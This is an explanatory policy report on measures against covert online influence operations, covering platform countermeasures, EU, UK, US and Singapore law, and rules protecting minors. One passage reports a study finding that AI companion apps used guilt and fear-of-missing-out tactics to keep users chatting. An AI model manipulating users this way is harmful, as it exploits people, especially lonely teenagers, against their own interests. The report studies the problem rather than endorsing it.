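In November 2025, X began to show the country or region where each account is based. Users soon found popular accounts that presented themselves as American patriots but were apparently run from abroad. The display may expose a lazy operator, but a VPN can defeat it, and some people already have other reasons to fake their location. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *Briefing*, describe Brazilian TikTok creators who taught followers to pose as residents of richer countries to earn more from the app.

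Weibo, a Chinese platform, provides better evidence. Yang and Xu (2025) studied comments on 165 government and media accounts before and after Weibo suddenly began displaying users' locations in 2022. Overseas users commented as much as before. Users in China became less willing to comment on local issues in other provinces, and more of the replies they got attacked them for where they came from. Emigrants who write about politics in their home country could face similar hostility on X, and displaying even the country may reveal too much about a dissident in hiding.

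Platforms can cut off payments to stop operators from buying advertisements or earning money. Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2023) reports that the company closed three accounts that a pro-Russian campaign linked to Slovakia used to earn money from advertising. Losing advertising income should hurt hoax pages run for profit far more than a campaign with a government budget.

Influence operations vary in how much they depend on advertising, as two networks in Meta's latest report show. One, which freelancers in France and Spain probably ran for Russian clients, spent about $21,400 on advertisements, and its pages had about 184,200 followers. It avoided the rules on political advertising by attracting people with patriotic, non-political advertisements and then showing them political posts. The other, a for-hire operation in Israel, spent about $100, so a ban on advertising would barely have affected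 it. It used automated fake accounts to boost its main accounts, which helped its Instagram accounts reach about 248,000 followers.

Nobody seems to have measured how many operations end when the money stops. Advertising is cheap. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues got 206,234 views for €130 with fake advertising accounts. A mistaken payment ban would harm small publishers most, since they may depend on one company for most of their income.

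Platforms use verification to make fake accounts more expensive, by asking for a phone number, an identity document or other evidence of a real person. Weak checks add almost nothing to the cost. In the same study, a fake account cost less than one euro cent on Instagram and about 72 cents on VKontakte, so 200 accounts would cost under €2 on Instagram and about €143 on VKontakte.

Stronger identity checks have also had disappointing results. South Korea required large websites to verify commenters' identities from 2007, but official figures show that the share of abusive comments fell only from 13.9 per cent before the rule to 13.0 per cent after it. These figures measure abuse rather than covert influence. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two Korean services, which shows the risk of collecting identity data. The country's constitutional court struck the rule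 down the next year.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a trusted issuer give each person one credential, which they can use to prove to a platform that they are a real individual without revealing who they are. The platform could then limit each person to a few accounts. Operators could still rent credentials from people who need money, and every employee of the Internet Research Agency would have passed the check because they were real people. The people most likely to lose access are those without documents and those who don't trust the issuer, such as dissidents whose government runs it.

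### What outsiders can still check

Researchers need platform data to judge any of these measures, and much of it has become harder to get. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the replacement, the Meta Content Library, gave a fuller picture because it included view counts and comments. Critics objected that the closure came less than three months before an American election and that most commercial newsrooms could not use the new library. X ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023.

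The companies' own reports vary widely. Meta gives follower counts and advertising spending for each network and publishes technical clues that other investigators can use. Google lists every campaign but usually gives one sentence on its language and political slant. TikTok (2024) introduced a separate report on covert operations that includes networks trying to return to the platform, and TikTok (2025) refers to monthly disclosures. Sunil (2026) noted in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* that X did not break down the suspensions by country.

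Outsiders could sometimes use the old tools to check whether a removed network had been fake or had contained ordinary activists. That is now much harder, and for most networks the public has to accept the platform's description.

### A cluster that includes real activists

Suppose that a month before an election, a platform finds 200 accounts attacking a proposed law. Its investigators are 90 per cent sure that an operator is coordinating the cluster. If they are right, 160 accounts are fake and 40 belong to real activists who share the same hashtags. If they are wrong, all 200 belong to activists. The expected number of real accounts is

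0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 200 = 56

and the other 144 are fake. So even at 90 per cent confidence, the platform should expect more than a quarter of the accounts to be genuine.

To compare its options, the platform has to measure both kinds of error on one scale. In this example, wrongly removing a real account counts as 10 points of harm. Ranking an activist's posts lower counts as 3 points, because followers can still see them. A verification request counts as 1.5 points on average, because most activists lose only a few minutes, but one in ten refuses or can't comply and loses the account.

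The responses also differ in how much harm the fake accounts can still do. Lower ranking leaves 20 per cent, if Facebook's old figure applies. Verification leaves 40 per cent, because the operator can keep posting until the deadline and pay people to pass the check. If *h* is the harm that one fake account would do if the platform left it alone, then

expected cost = 56 × (cost per real account) + 144 × (share of harm left) × *h*

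All the point values are invented, but they make the trade-off visible.

| Response | Cost per real account | Share of harm left | Total if *h* = 1 | Total if *h* = 5 | Total if *h* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 100% | 144 | 720 | 2,880 |
| Request for verification | 1.5 | 40% | **142** | 372 | 1,236 |
| Lower ranking | 3 | 20% | 197 | **312** | 744 |
| Removal | 10 | 0% | 560 | 560 | **560** |

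When *h* is 1, as it might be for a campaign that hardly anyone reads, verification is barely better than doing nothing. Lower ranking is best for a more harmful campaign. Removal is best only when *h* is above about 14, which means one fake account would have to do more harm than wrongly deleting an activist's account. Accounts that send voters to the wrong polling station on the day before an election might do that much harm.

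This comparison still overstates the benefit of removal, because it assumes that the operator never returns. If the operator rebuilds enough to do a fifth of the original harm, removal reduces the operation's harm no more than lower ranking does and hurts the activists more, so it is never the better choice.

Even if the platform were 99 per cent confident about the cluster, the expected number of real accounts would fall only from 56 to about 42, because most of them are bystanders in a real operation. The platform would do better to sort the accounts individually, using private evidence such as shared devices or payment details. It could then remove the accounts that clearly belong to the operator and lower the ranking of the doubtful ones until their owners have had a chance to verify or appeal.

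## Applying the law on covert influence and AI-generated content

Platforms can choose whether to act against a campaign, and the most they can do to its operators is close their accounts. Governments can force platforms to act, and can fine or imprison the people responsible. Few governments do this through a single law on influence operations. Separate rules cover deceptive acts, platforms' systems, AI systems and their output, and political advertisements, so a campaign can break one rule while complying with the others.

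| Rule | Who must do what | In force since | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK foreign interference offence | Nobody may use deception for a foreign power to interfere in British public life | December 2023 | 14 years in prison |
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act | People doing political work for foreign principals must register | 1938 | 5 years in prison |
| Singapore's Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act | Platforms must obey a minister's orders, and nobody may covertly publish for a foreign principal against the public interest | July 2022 | 14 years in prison |
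| EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms must reduce risks to elections and give researchers data | August 2023 | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms must reduce illegal content, including foreign interference | March 2025 | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Nobody may supply or use AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
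| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers must mark AI output, and organisations must label deepfakes and some texts | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU political advertising regulation | Advertisers and publishers must reveal who paid | October 2025 | 6% of turnover |

### The deceptive act

The British offence comes closest to a ban on influence operations as such. Prosecutors must prove that someone used a prohibited method, acted for a foreign power or meant to benefit one, and intended to interfere in public life or was reckless about doing so. One prohibited method is misrepresentation, which includes lying about who you are and presenting true information in a misleading way. A campaign that posts only accurate news stories could therefore be a crime if it is run for a foreign ministry through accounts posing as British voters.

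The offence applies only when a foreign power is involved, meaning a foreign government, its agencies or a governing party. The consultancy that invented residents while secretly working for a rival hospital chain would not commit it. Since July 2025, a separate British scheme has required people to register if a foreign power directs them to do political influence work. Failing to register is easier to prove than interference, because prosecutors don't have to show what the work was meant to achieve.

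The United States has no general offence of covert influence, so prosecutors use other laws. In 2018, they charged 13 Russians and three companies over the Internet Research Agency's work, mainly with conspiracy to defraud the United States. None of the 13 stood trial. One company contested the charges, and the Justice Department dropped the case against it in 2020, partly to avoid revealing sensitive evidence. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, which probably excludes most online campaigns.

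In Singapore, the home affairs minister can order platforms to block accounts without going to court. The minister must suspect that a foreign principal is behind the online activity and consider action to be in the public interest. Appeals go to a special tribunal, and ordinary courts can review only whether the government followed the correct procedure. In July 2024, the ministry ordered five platforms to block 95 accounts that it linked to Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman. Such an order is much faster than a prosecution, but the public has to trust the government about who was responsible.

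### The platform's systems

The strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these platforms must assess how their services, including their recommender systems, could harm elections and public debate. They must consider manipulation by fake accounts, reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. They must also keep a searchable archive of advertisements and give eligible researchers access to public data. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data too, such as records that could show how often TikTok recommended Călin Georgescu's videos.

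A platform breaks these rules by managing a risk badly, so missing one network is not necessarily a breach. Cases are slow because the European Commission, which enforces the rules against the largest platforms, has to examine a whole system. In December 2024, it opened a case against TikTok over the Romanian election. According to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the case covers TikTok's policies on paid political content and coordinated manipulation of its recommender system.

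DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence nearly 22 months later. A spokesman said other European elections could provide more evidence. The Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's main feed in November 2026, but it concerns mental health, not elections (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

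Even a decision against TikTok would cover only part of what happened. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* describes how Georgescu's campaign sent material to thousands of volunteers on Telegram and instructed them to personalise it before posting. Telegram did not have the duties of a very large platform, and this kind of political coordination is not necessarily illegal.

The Commission has gone further against X, fining it €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. According to the legal journal eucrim, the fine was for a misleading blue checkmark, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. All three make deception harder to spot, but the decision did not establish whether X does enough to stop influence operations. Digital Watch's *EU targets X for breaking the Digital Services Act* notes that a wider investigation into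 manipulation on X continued after the fine.

In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to improve its archive and researchers' access, and gave the company six months to carry it out. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and the US Justice Department has applied to support X's case, Cook and Chan report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

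Another weakness is that platforms write their own risk assessments. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X's three annual reports never assessed its chatbot, Grok. The Commission is investigating Grok over sexualised images, including images of children, and had not reached a decision by early December. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission can't enforce the law against such clearly illegal content, it has little hope of enforcing it against disinformation.

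The UK's Online Safety Act depends more on identifying crimes. Platforms must assess and reduce the risk that people will use them for foreign interference, and remove content once they have reasonable grounds to infer an offence. If a platform can't tell whether a foreign government is behind a network, it can still remove the accounts under its own rules, but the Act may not require it to.

American lawmakers have much less room to impose such duties. Section 230, passed in 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as speech. An American law requiring platforms to protect "civic discourse" would probably fail in court, though a narrower duty to publish an advertising archive might survive.

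### The AI system and its output

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour of a person or a group of persons" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). The techniques must also impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make one they would not otherwise have made. Because the effect is enough, the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*).

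The ban appears to cover influence operations, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The law firm Freshfields lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. A campaign that frightens patients away from treatment would easily fit this list, but a vote based on a false impression of public opinion would not. Persuasion trials would be of limited help in court because an average shift of a few points doesn't show which people made a different decision. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are non-binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*.

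Article 50 is easier to apply because it doesn't require proof of harm. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks in generated content. Deployers (organisations and professionals that use AI) must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or it is under editorial control.

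These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to mark their output, an extension that has now ended. The amendment did not change the date for the ban on manipulation. Organisations had little time to prepare because the Commission published its guidelines on Article 50 less than two weeks before the August deadline, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026).

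The exemptions from the AI Act's labelling rules matter more to operators than the deadlines. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and shares it on social media does not have to label it. A supporter could therefore spread an unlabelled fake that a paid campaigner would have to label. AI-generated text can be exempt if a knowledgeable person reviews its substance, but a spell-check does not count as human review.

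National authorities will do most of the enforcement, but the Commission handles AI built into the largest platforms. Under the amendment, the Commission starts its examination of that AI from the platforms' DSA risk assessments. X's reports would have given it no basis for starting an examination of Grok.

### Why American courts reject many deepfake laws

The First Amendment protects much false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who lied about receiving the Medal of Honor. The government may still punish fraud and defamation, which cause specific harm, but it has no general power to punish lies. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court protected a woman who handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A law against hiding who is behind a political message therefore needs a strong justification, at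 least when it applies to individuals.

At least 28 US states had passed deepfake laws by the end of 2025. Most require a label or restrict deceptive images, audio and video of candidates shortly before an election. Texas made some election deepfakes a crime in 2019. Minnesota's law allows prison sentences of up to five years for repeat offenders.

The clearest legal defeat was in California, where a federal judge struck down two laws on deceptive election content in *Kohls v. Bonta*. One law let people sue over such content and required labels on parody. Christopher Kohls had posted a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, and the required lettering was so large that it would have filled the screen. The judge suspended most of this law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025, finding that it restricted far more speech than necessary because people could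 answer a misleading video with more speech. He struck down the other law, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, because it conflicted with Section 230.

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law, but in January 2025 a judge refused to suspend it. The judge found that Kohls's obvious parody fell outside the law and that a legislator who had joined the case had waited too long to sue. The judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

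Narrower rules are more likely to hold up in court. The Supreme Court indicated in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may ban messages intended to mislead people about how to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, a political consultant, $6 million over calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary. The fine was for using a false caller ID, so the commission didn't need to judge the calls' political content. A jury later acquitted Kramer of state criminal charges.

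Most deepfake laws would not cover the operations described earlier, because they relied mainly on written text. California's bot law, in force since 2019, does cover text. It forbids using an automated account to influence a vote while misleading people about its artificial identity. But it applies only if software produces substantially all of the account's activity, so an operator who has staff approve and publish posts may avoid it.

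### The political advertisement

Advertising law can require advertisers to disclose funding without deciding whether a message is true. Under the EU regulation, a political advertisement must carry a label and name its sponsor, and readers must be able to find out what it cost and whether it was targeted. Advertisers can use personal data for online targeting only with explicit consent. In the three months before an election or referendum, companies may not sell political advertising services to most sponsors from outside the EU.

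The definition covers paid influencers, such as those in Romania who praised an unnamed ideal candidate. It excludes people who express their own opinions without payment. Meta and Google decided to stop selling political advertisements in the EU before the regulation took full effect. This removed an easy route for operators, but small parties had also used these advertisements to reach voters. An operator can still disguise a political message as an ordinary advertisement, as the freelancers in France and Spain did with patriotic pages.

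Since November 2023, British law has required online campaign material to name its promoter. American law requires disclaimers on many paid political advertisements and bans foreign spending on candidate elections. A federal court upheld that ban in *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), but noted that it does not stop foreigners from spending money to argue about political issues. In 2021, the Federal Election Commission concluded that the ban did not cover state ballot measures, although some states have their own bans.

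### Fewer federal investigators in the United States

In 2025, the United States closed or cut most of the federal offices that worked on foreign influence operations. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February. The same month, the cybersecurity agency CISA put its election misinformation staff on leave. In April, the State Department closed the office that had replaced its Global Engagement Center after the center lost its legal authority the previous December. In August, the Director of National Intelligence announced that she would largely dismantle the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated the intelligence agencies' work.

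Before the cuts, these agencies could expose an operation quickly. In October 2024, a video appeared to show someone destroying ballots for Donald Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The next day, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publicly attributed the video to Russian actors. Companies can expose fake accounts too, but they can't draw on intercepted communications.

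Officials in the Trump administration said that some of these offices had helped to censor Americans by pressing platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court dismissed a similar complaint in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) because the plaintiffs could not show that officials had caused platforms to restrict their posts. It did not decide whether the officials had acted lawfully. Concern about censorship could justify strict limits on officials' contacts with platforms, but it is a weaker reason to stop investigating foreign governments.

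Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They can then hold hearings on the closures and propose money to rebuild the offices, but new legislation needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, an existing proposal, would ban certain deceptive AI media about federal candidates. Even if it passed, it would face many of the objections that defeated California's law.

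### A foreign firm with honest employees

In a hypothetical case, a foreign ministry secretly pays a firm outside the EU to turn voters in a member state against a port contract before a referendum. The firm runs an open-weight model on its own computers to write posts for 200 invented residents and draft articles for a local news site. Four local journalists, who think they work for an ordinary start-up, check and publish the articles. The firm also buys advertisements. Most of the material is accurate.

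The table shows how the EU's rules apply to this campaign, then what would happen if the firm ran a similar one in the UK, the United States or Singapore.

| Rule | Where it bites | Where it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | The firm uses AI to deceive people, and its output reaches the EU | Significant harm is hard to prove |
| AI Act, marking and labelling | The firm should mark the output and label some of its texts | The journalists' review may exempt the articles |
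| Digital Services Act | Large platforms must reduce the risk of fake accounts | The firm has no duties, and nor does a small news site as a large platform |
| Political advertising | Publishers must refuse a foreign sponsor near the vote | A local front company can hide the sponsor |
| UK foreign interference | The managers lied about who was speaking, for a foreign power | The managers are abroad, and the journalists did not know |
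| US law | The firm's managers should register as foreign agents | Prosecutors now bring few such charges, and the federal spending ban does not cover ballot measures |
| Singapore's law | The minister can have the accounts blocked within days | Blocking does not reach the people who run the firm |

If the journalists really examine the substance of the articles, and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing them, the articles need no AI label. Readers would then get a text that honest people had checked, with no indication that a foreign ministry had paid for it. The law works as intended here, since Article 50 is about whether a machine wrote the text unsupervised. The journalists themselves do not have a deployer's duties, because the Commission does not treat employees who follow a company's instructions as separate deployers.

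The invented residents' posts have no such editor, so the firm might have to label them. It could argue that a resident's complaint about the port is an opinion and does not "inform the public", but making that argument in public would require admitting that the resident doesn't exist.

Using an open-weight model doesn't exempt the firm either. The AI Act's exception for free and open-source systems excludes those covered by Articles 5 and 50, according to a summary by EOLE, a conference on open-source law. A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI 16 open source artificial intelligence* concludes that the exception may have little practical effect because the list of exclusions is so long. If the firm builds its own posting system around the model, it probably becomes the provider of that system and would then have to mark the output, even though it has the strongest reason to ignore that duty.

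If a mining company had paid for the campaign, the British offence would no longer apply unless the firm also meant to benefit a foreign government. Singapore's law would still apply because it covers foreign businesses, and the EU's rules would still apply because they don't depend on a foreign state's involvement. The journalists' knowledge also matters. If they found instructions from the ministry and carried on, a British court could decide that they ought to have known whom they were working for.

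These penalties may not worry the firm much. If regulators had a one in ten chance of identifying it, and then a one in ten chance of collecting the money, even the maximum €15 million fine for unlabelled content would cost it only €150,000 on average. Those odds are invented, but the example suggests that rules for platforms and advertising sellers, which have offices and revenue in Europe, will usually have more effect than rules for the operator.

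### Whether these laws invite censorship

American officials are the most powerful critics of the European approach. Cook and Chan report that these officials have described the DSA as online censorship, and a Justice Department official called the case against X "regulatory overreach". Part of the objection is that a platform facing a fine of 6 per cent of its turnover for leaving up too much, and no comparable fine for removing too much, may delete lawful posts to be safe. "Civic discourse" is also vague, and a government could come to see its opponents' success as a threat to it.

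Defenders reply that the rules target deception, whatever the viewpoint. The British offence would apply equally to covert campaigns for and against a policy. DailyBusiness.ro reports that the Commission's spokesman denied that it wanted to decide who should win elections. The DSA also requires platforms to consider the risk to free expression, explain removals to users and let them appeal.

The X fine fits the defenders' description better than the critics'. X could have fixed its checkmark, archive and data access without removing any opinions. Better access for researchers would even help the critics, since outsiders could check whether a platform suppresses one side. The Justice Department's complaint was partly about the EU's authority over American companies, which is a separate issue.

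The critics have a much stronger case against rules that require someone to judge whether political content is misleading. California's law covered an obvious parody. Singapore's ministers have used a separate law on online falsehoods to order corrections from opposition politicians, and the foreign interference law gives them similar discretion. The DSA's duty to reduce risks to elections is harder to classify because a platform can meet it by removing fake accounts or by lowering the rank of "divisive" opinions, and only the first is clearly about deception.

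A neutral rule can be unfair if officials apply it only to their opponents. Rules against hidden identities could also expose dissidents and whistleblowers. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by limiting disclosure duties to paid or organised campaigns and requiring regulators to publish which cases they opened, which they declined, and which political side the content favoured.

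## Protecting minors from manipulative feeds and chatbots

Most laws on covert influence give children no more protection than adults. Governments have recently added rules that restrict minors' ability to open social media accounts, what feeds and advertisements can show them, and how chatbots can interact with them. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules to reduce overuse, self-harm and contact with predators, so any protection from influence operations is largely a side effect.

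### How minors judge, trust and respond

The best evidence on whether teenagers can spot a deceptive source predates modern language models. In *Students' Civic Online Reasoning* (2021), Breakstone, Smith and colleagues gave 3,446 American high school students a video that supposedly showed ballot stuffing in the United States but was filmed in Russia. Just over half called it strong evidence of American voter fraud. All the students could search the web, but only three found out where the video came from.

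That test measured source checking, not the ability to recognise AI-generated content. Nobody seems to have run a national test of similar size with AI-generated posts. Adults do little better than chance at recognising the harder AI-written tweets, so teenagers may be no worse at this than adults.

There is even less evidence on persuasion. The large chatbot trials described earlier recruited adults, partly because research on children requires parental consent and stricter ethical review. Krosnick and Alwin (1989) found that Americans' political attitudes changed most easily in early adulthood, so a chatbot could plausibly shift a 16-year-old's views more than a 40-year-old's. But their data started at voting age, and trials on adults are not a sound basis for estimating the size of the effect on teenagers.

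The American charity Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). It found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion, a chatbot used as a friend or character to talk to, and about half used one regularly. A third had discussed something important with a companion instead of a person. Half said they distrusted what companions told them, but 13- and 14-year-olds trusted the advice more than older teenagers did. The survey's definition of a companion was broad, so some respondents may have counted ordinary use of ChatGPT.

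A survey like this can't show whether companions make teenagers lonely or lonely teenagers seek out companions. The evidence that some companions manipulate their users is stronger. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how popular apps replied when people said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In experiments, these tactics kept adults chatting for longer. The aim was commercial, but an influence operator could use the same tactics to keep someone talking.

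### Minors in influence operations

Minors have taken part in influence operations, though few cases are known. In September 2020, the Washington Post reported that teenagers in Arizona, some of them under 18, were being paid to post near-identical political messages from their own accounts on behalf of Turning Point Action, a conservative group. The group called the posts sincere activism by real people. Facebook later banned Rally Forge, the marketing firm involved. In 2016, teenagers in the Macedonian town of Veles ran fake American political news sites, mainly to earn advertising money.

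More recently, Dark Clark tricked schools in Peru into holding events about Ukraine, which pupils presumably attended. That would make it one of the clearest cases of an influence operation reaching children. Ukraine's security service has also accused Russian handlers of recruiting teenagers over Telegram for arson and other sabotage. Such recruitment differs from an influence operation, but the accusation suggests that a hostile state is willing to approach minors online.

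None of this shows how often covert campaigns target minors. Takedown reports usually don't give the audience's ages. Many operations must reach some teenagers simply because teenagers use the same platforms as everyone else.

### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Platforms that don't comply risk fines of up to A$109.2 million, but children and parents face no penalty. *'You can just lie about your age'* (Kaye, 2026) lists radicalisation among the problems the government aimed to combat, along with cyberbullying, eating disorders and poor physical health.

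Social Media Today reported that platforms removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the early months. That is more than twice the number of Australians aged 10 to 15, so many children must have had several accounts, and some of the accounts were probably dormant. The number of accounts is therefore a poor measure of how many children stopped using social media.

The official evaluation, the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), provides better evidence. The commissioner, who regulates online safety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the rule took effect and again about three months later.

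| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent unaware that the child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Account ownership fell by about a fifth, but use fell by only a twentieth. Children can watch YouTube without logging in, and some borrow a parent's or sibling's account. The survey had no comparison group, and the children were a few months older when surveyed again. Older children use social media more, so the rule's effect may be slightly larger than these figures.

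Of the children who still had accounts, 50.2 per cent said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age, and another 18.2 per cent said it had estimated their age wrongly. Platforms' failure to check ages was a bigger obstacle than deliberate evasion, although 37.1 per cent had listed their age as 16 or above.

Later research has had similar results. A study in *JAMA Pediatrics* of 136 Australians aged 14 and 15, described in Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026), found that 57 had lost an account but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. Hannah Jarman of Deakin University found that more than nine in ten of the 12- to 17-year-olds she surveyed reported no change, according to The Queenslander's *‘I went from 15 to 53’* (2026). That figure is weaker evidence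 against the ban than it seems, because the ban doesn't cover 16- and 17-year-olds.

The commissioner is now investigating Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. In December 2026, TikTok received the first fine under the new rules, A$364,000 for allegedly withholding documents. The government accuses the platforms of complying slowly to deter other countries from following Australia, according to CNA's *Australia's social media ban turns one, but most teens are still online* (2026). EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reported that legal challenges were due for hearings in November.

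The first year therefore shows that weak enforcement produces weak results, but not what a well-enforced minimum age would do. It also provides no evidence about manipulation. The only online harms the commissioner measured at three months were problems of control, such as compulsive use.

### Europe's proposal and France's defeat

The EU has no minimum age for social media. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16, by 483 votes to 92 with 86 abstentions, according to its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. Under the proposal, 13- to 16-year-olds could use social media with a parent's consent.

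The European Commission proposed a lower age in its KIDS Act in September 2026. According to *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026), children under 13 could use only child-friendly video services, through an account that a parent controls. Those aged 13 and 14 could have a parent-managed "mini account" with few contacts and an hour's use a day. From 15 they could open their own accounts, but until 18 they would have no infinite scroll, no feed based on tracking and no messages from strangers. AI companions would be off by default for all minors.

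Platforms would have to show that their services are safe, and could be fined up to 6 per cent of worldwide revenue for breaking the rules. The Commission would have to finish investigations within 90 days, according to LaCasse in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. By contrast, the Romanian election case against TikTok is now two years old. The Parliament and the member states still have to approve the law, as Smalley (2026) notes in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*.

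In July 2026, France became the first EU country to ban social media for under-15s, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*. The Constitutional Council then struck the ban down. Inside Privacy reports that the council found the restriction on free expression disproportionate and faulted the legislature for failing to protect people's privacy during the required age checks. The ruling doesn't bind the EU, but it suggests that a court may accept a tiered law with privacy safeguards more readily than a flat ban.

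### Limits on feeds and advertisements

A second kind of rule lets minors stay on a platform but changes what the platform shows them. New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) requires a parent's consent before a platform can give anyone under 18 an "addictive feed", meaning one that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or their device. Without consent, minors could still see posts in chronological order from accounts they follow. The state's attorney general proposed detailed rules in September 2025, and the Act takes effect 180 days after she completes them.

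California's law, SB 976, is similar. Until 1 January 2027, it applies only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor. After that, companies must take reasonable steps to find out. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argued that the law violated the companies' freedom of speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court blocked a provision on hiding the number of likes but let most of the law stand. The judges reasoned that whether a feed counts as a platform's own speech may depend on how its algorithm works, so a trade group could not settle the question for all its members at once. Google, Meta and TikTok then brought their own cases.

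The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on Article 28 of the Digital Services Act cover many of the same topics. They recommend that platforms make minors' accounts private and turn off autoplay and night-time notifications by default, and that feeds rely more on what children say they want than on tracking their behaviour. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform has met its binding duty to protect minors.

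The rules on advertising to minors are older and simpler. Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms to show ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. The EU's political advertising regulation forbids targeting political ads at anyone known to be more than a year below voting age. Since 2023, Meta has let advertisers target teenagers only by age and location.

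These bans don't cover untargeted advertising or posts that nobody paid the platform to show, so they would barely affect a covert campaign that pays influencers directly.

### Duties on chatbots

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty so as to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Unlike the Act's ban on manipulation, it applies whatever technique the system uses to exploit them. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a toy that rewards children for increasingly dangerous challenges. The ban would probably also cover a companion chatbot that urges a lonely 13-year-old to stop eating, but probably not one that nudges a 17-year-old towards a political party, because significant harm would be hard to show.

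California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for that user. People harmed by a violation can sue.

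Legislators dropped an earlier clause against unpredictable rewards designed to keep users engaged, so the final law restricts manipulation much less than it might have. Reminding teenagers every three hours that a companion is software is also a weak remedy for attachment, because most who confide in one presumably know that already.

### Rules against overuse and rules against manipulation

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced new EU measures in May 2026 and listed harms of sleep deprivation, depression, anxiety, self-harm, addictive behaviour, cyberbullying, grooming, exploitation and suicide, according to Emirates 24/7's *EU targets social media ‘addictive design’ with new child protection rules* (2026). Her list did not include covert political influence. A law can reduce all these harms without hindering an influence operator, so the table covers only the effect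 on a covert campaign aimed at teenagers.

| Rule | Written mainly against | Effect on a covert campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | Overuse and harmful contact | Smaller young audience, if platforms enforce it |
| Limits on personalised feeds | Overuse | Fewer recommended posts from strangers, but influencers and private groups still work |
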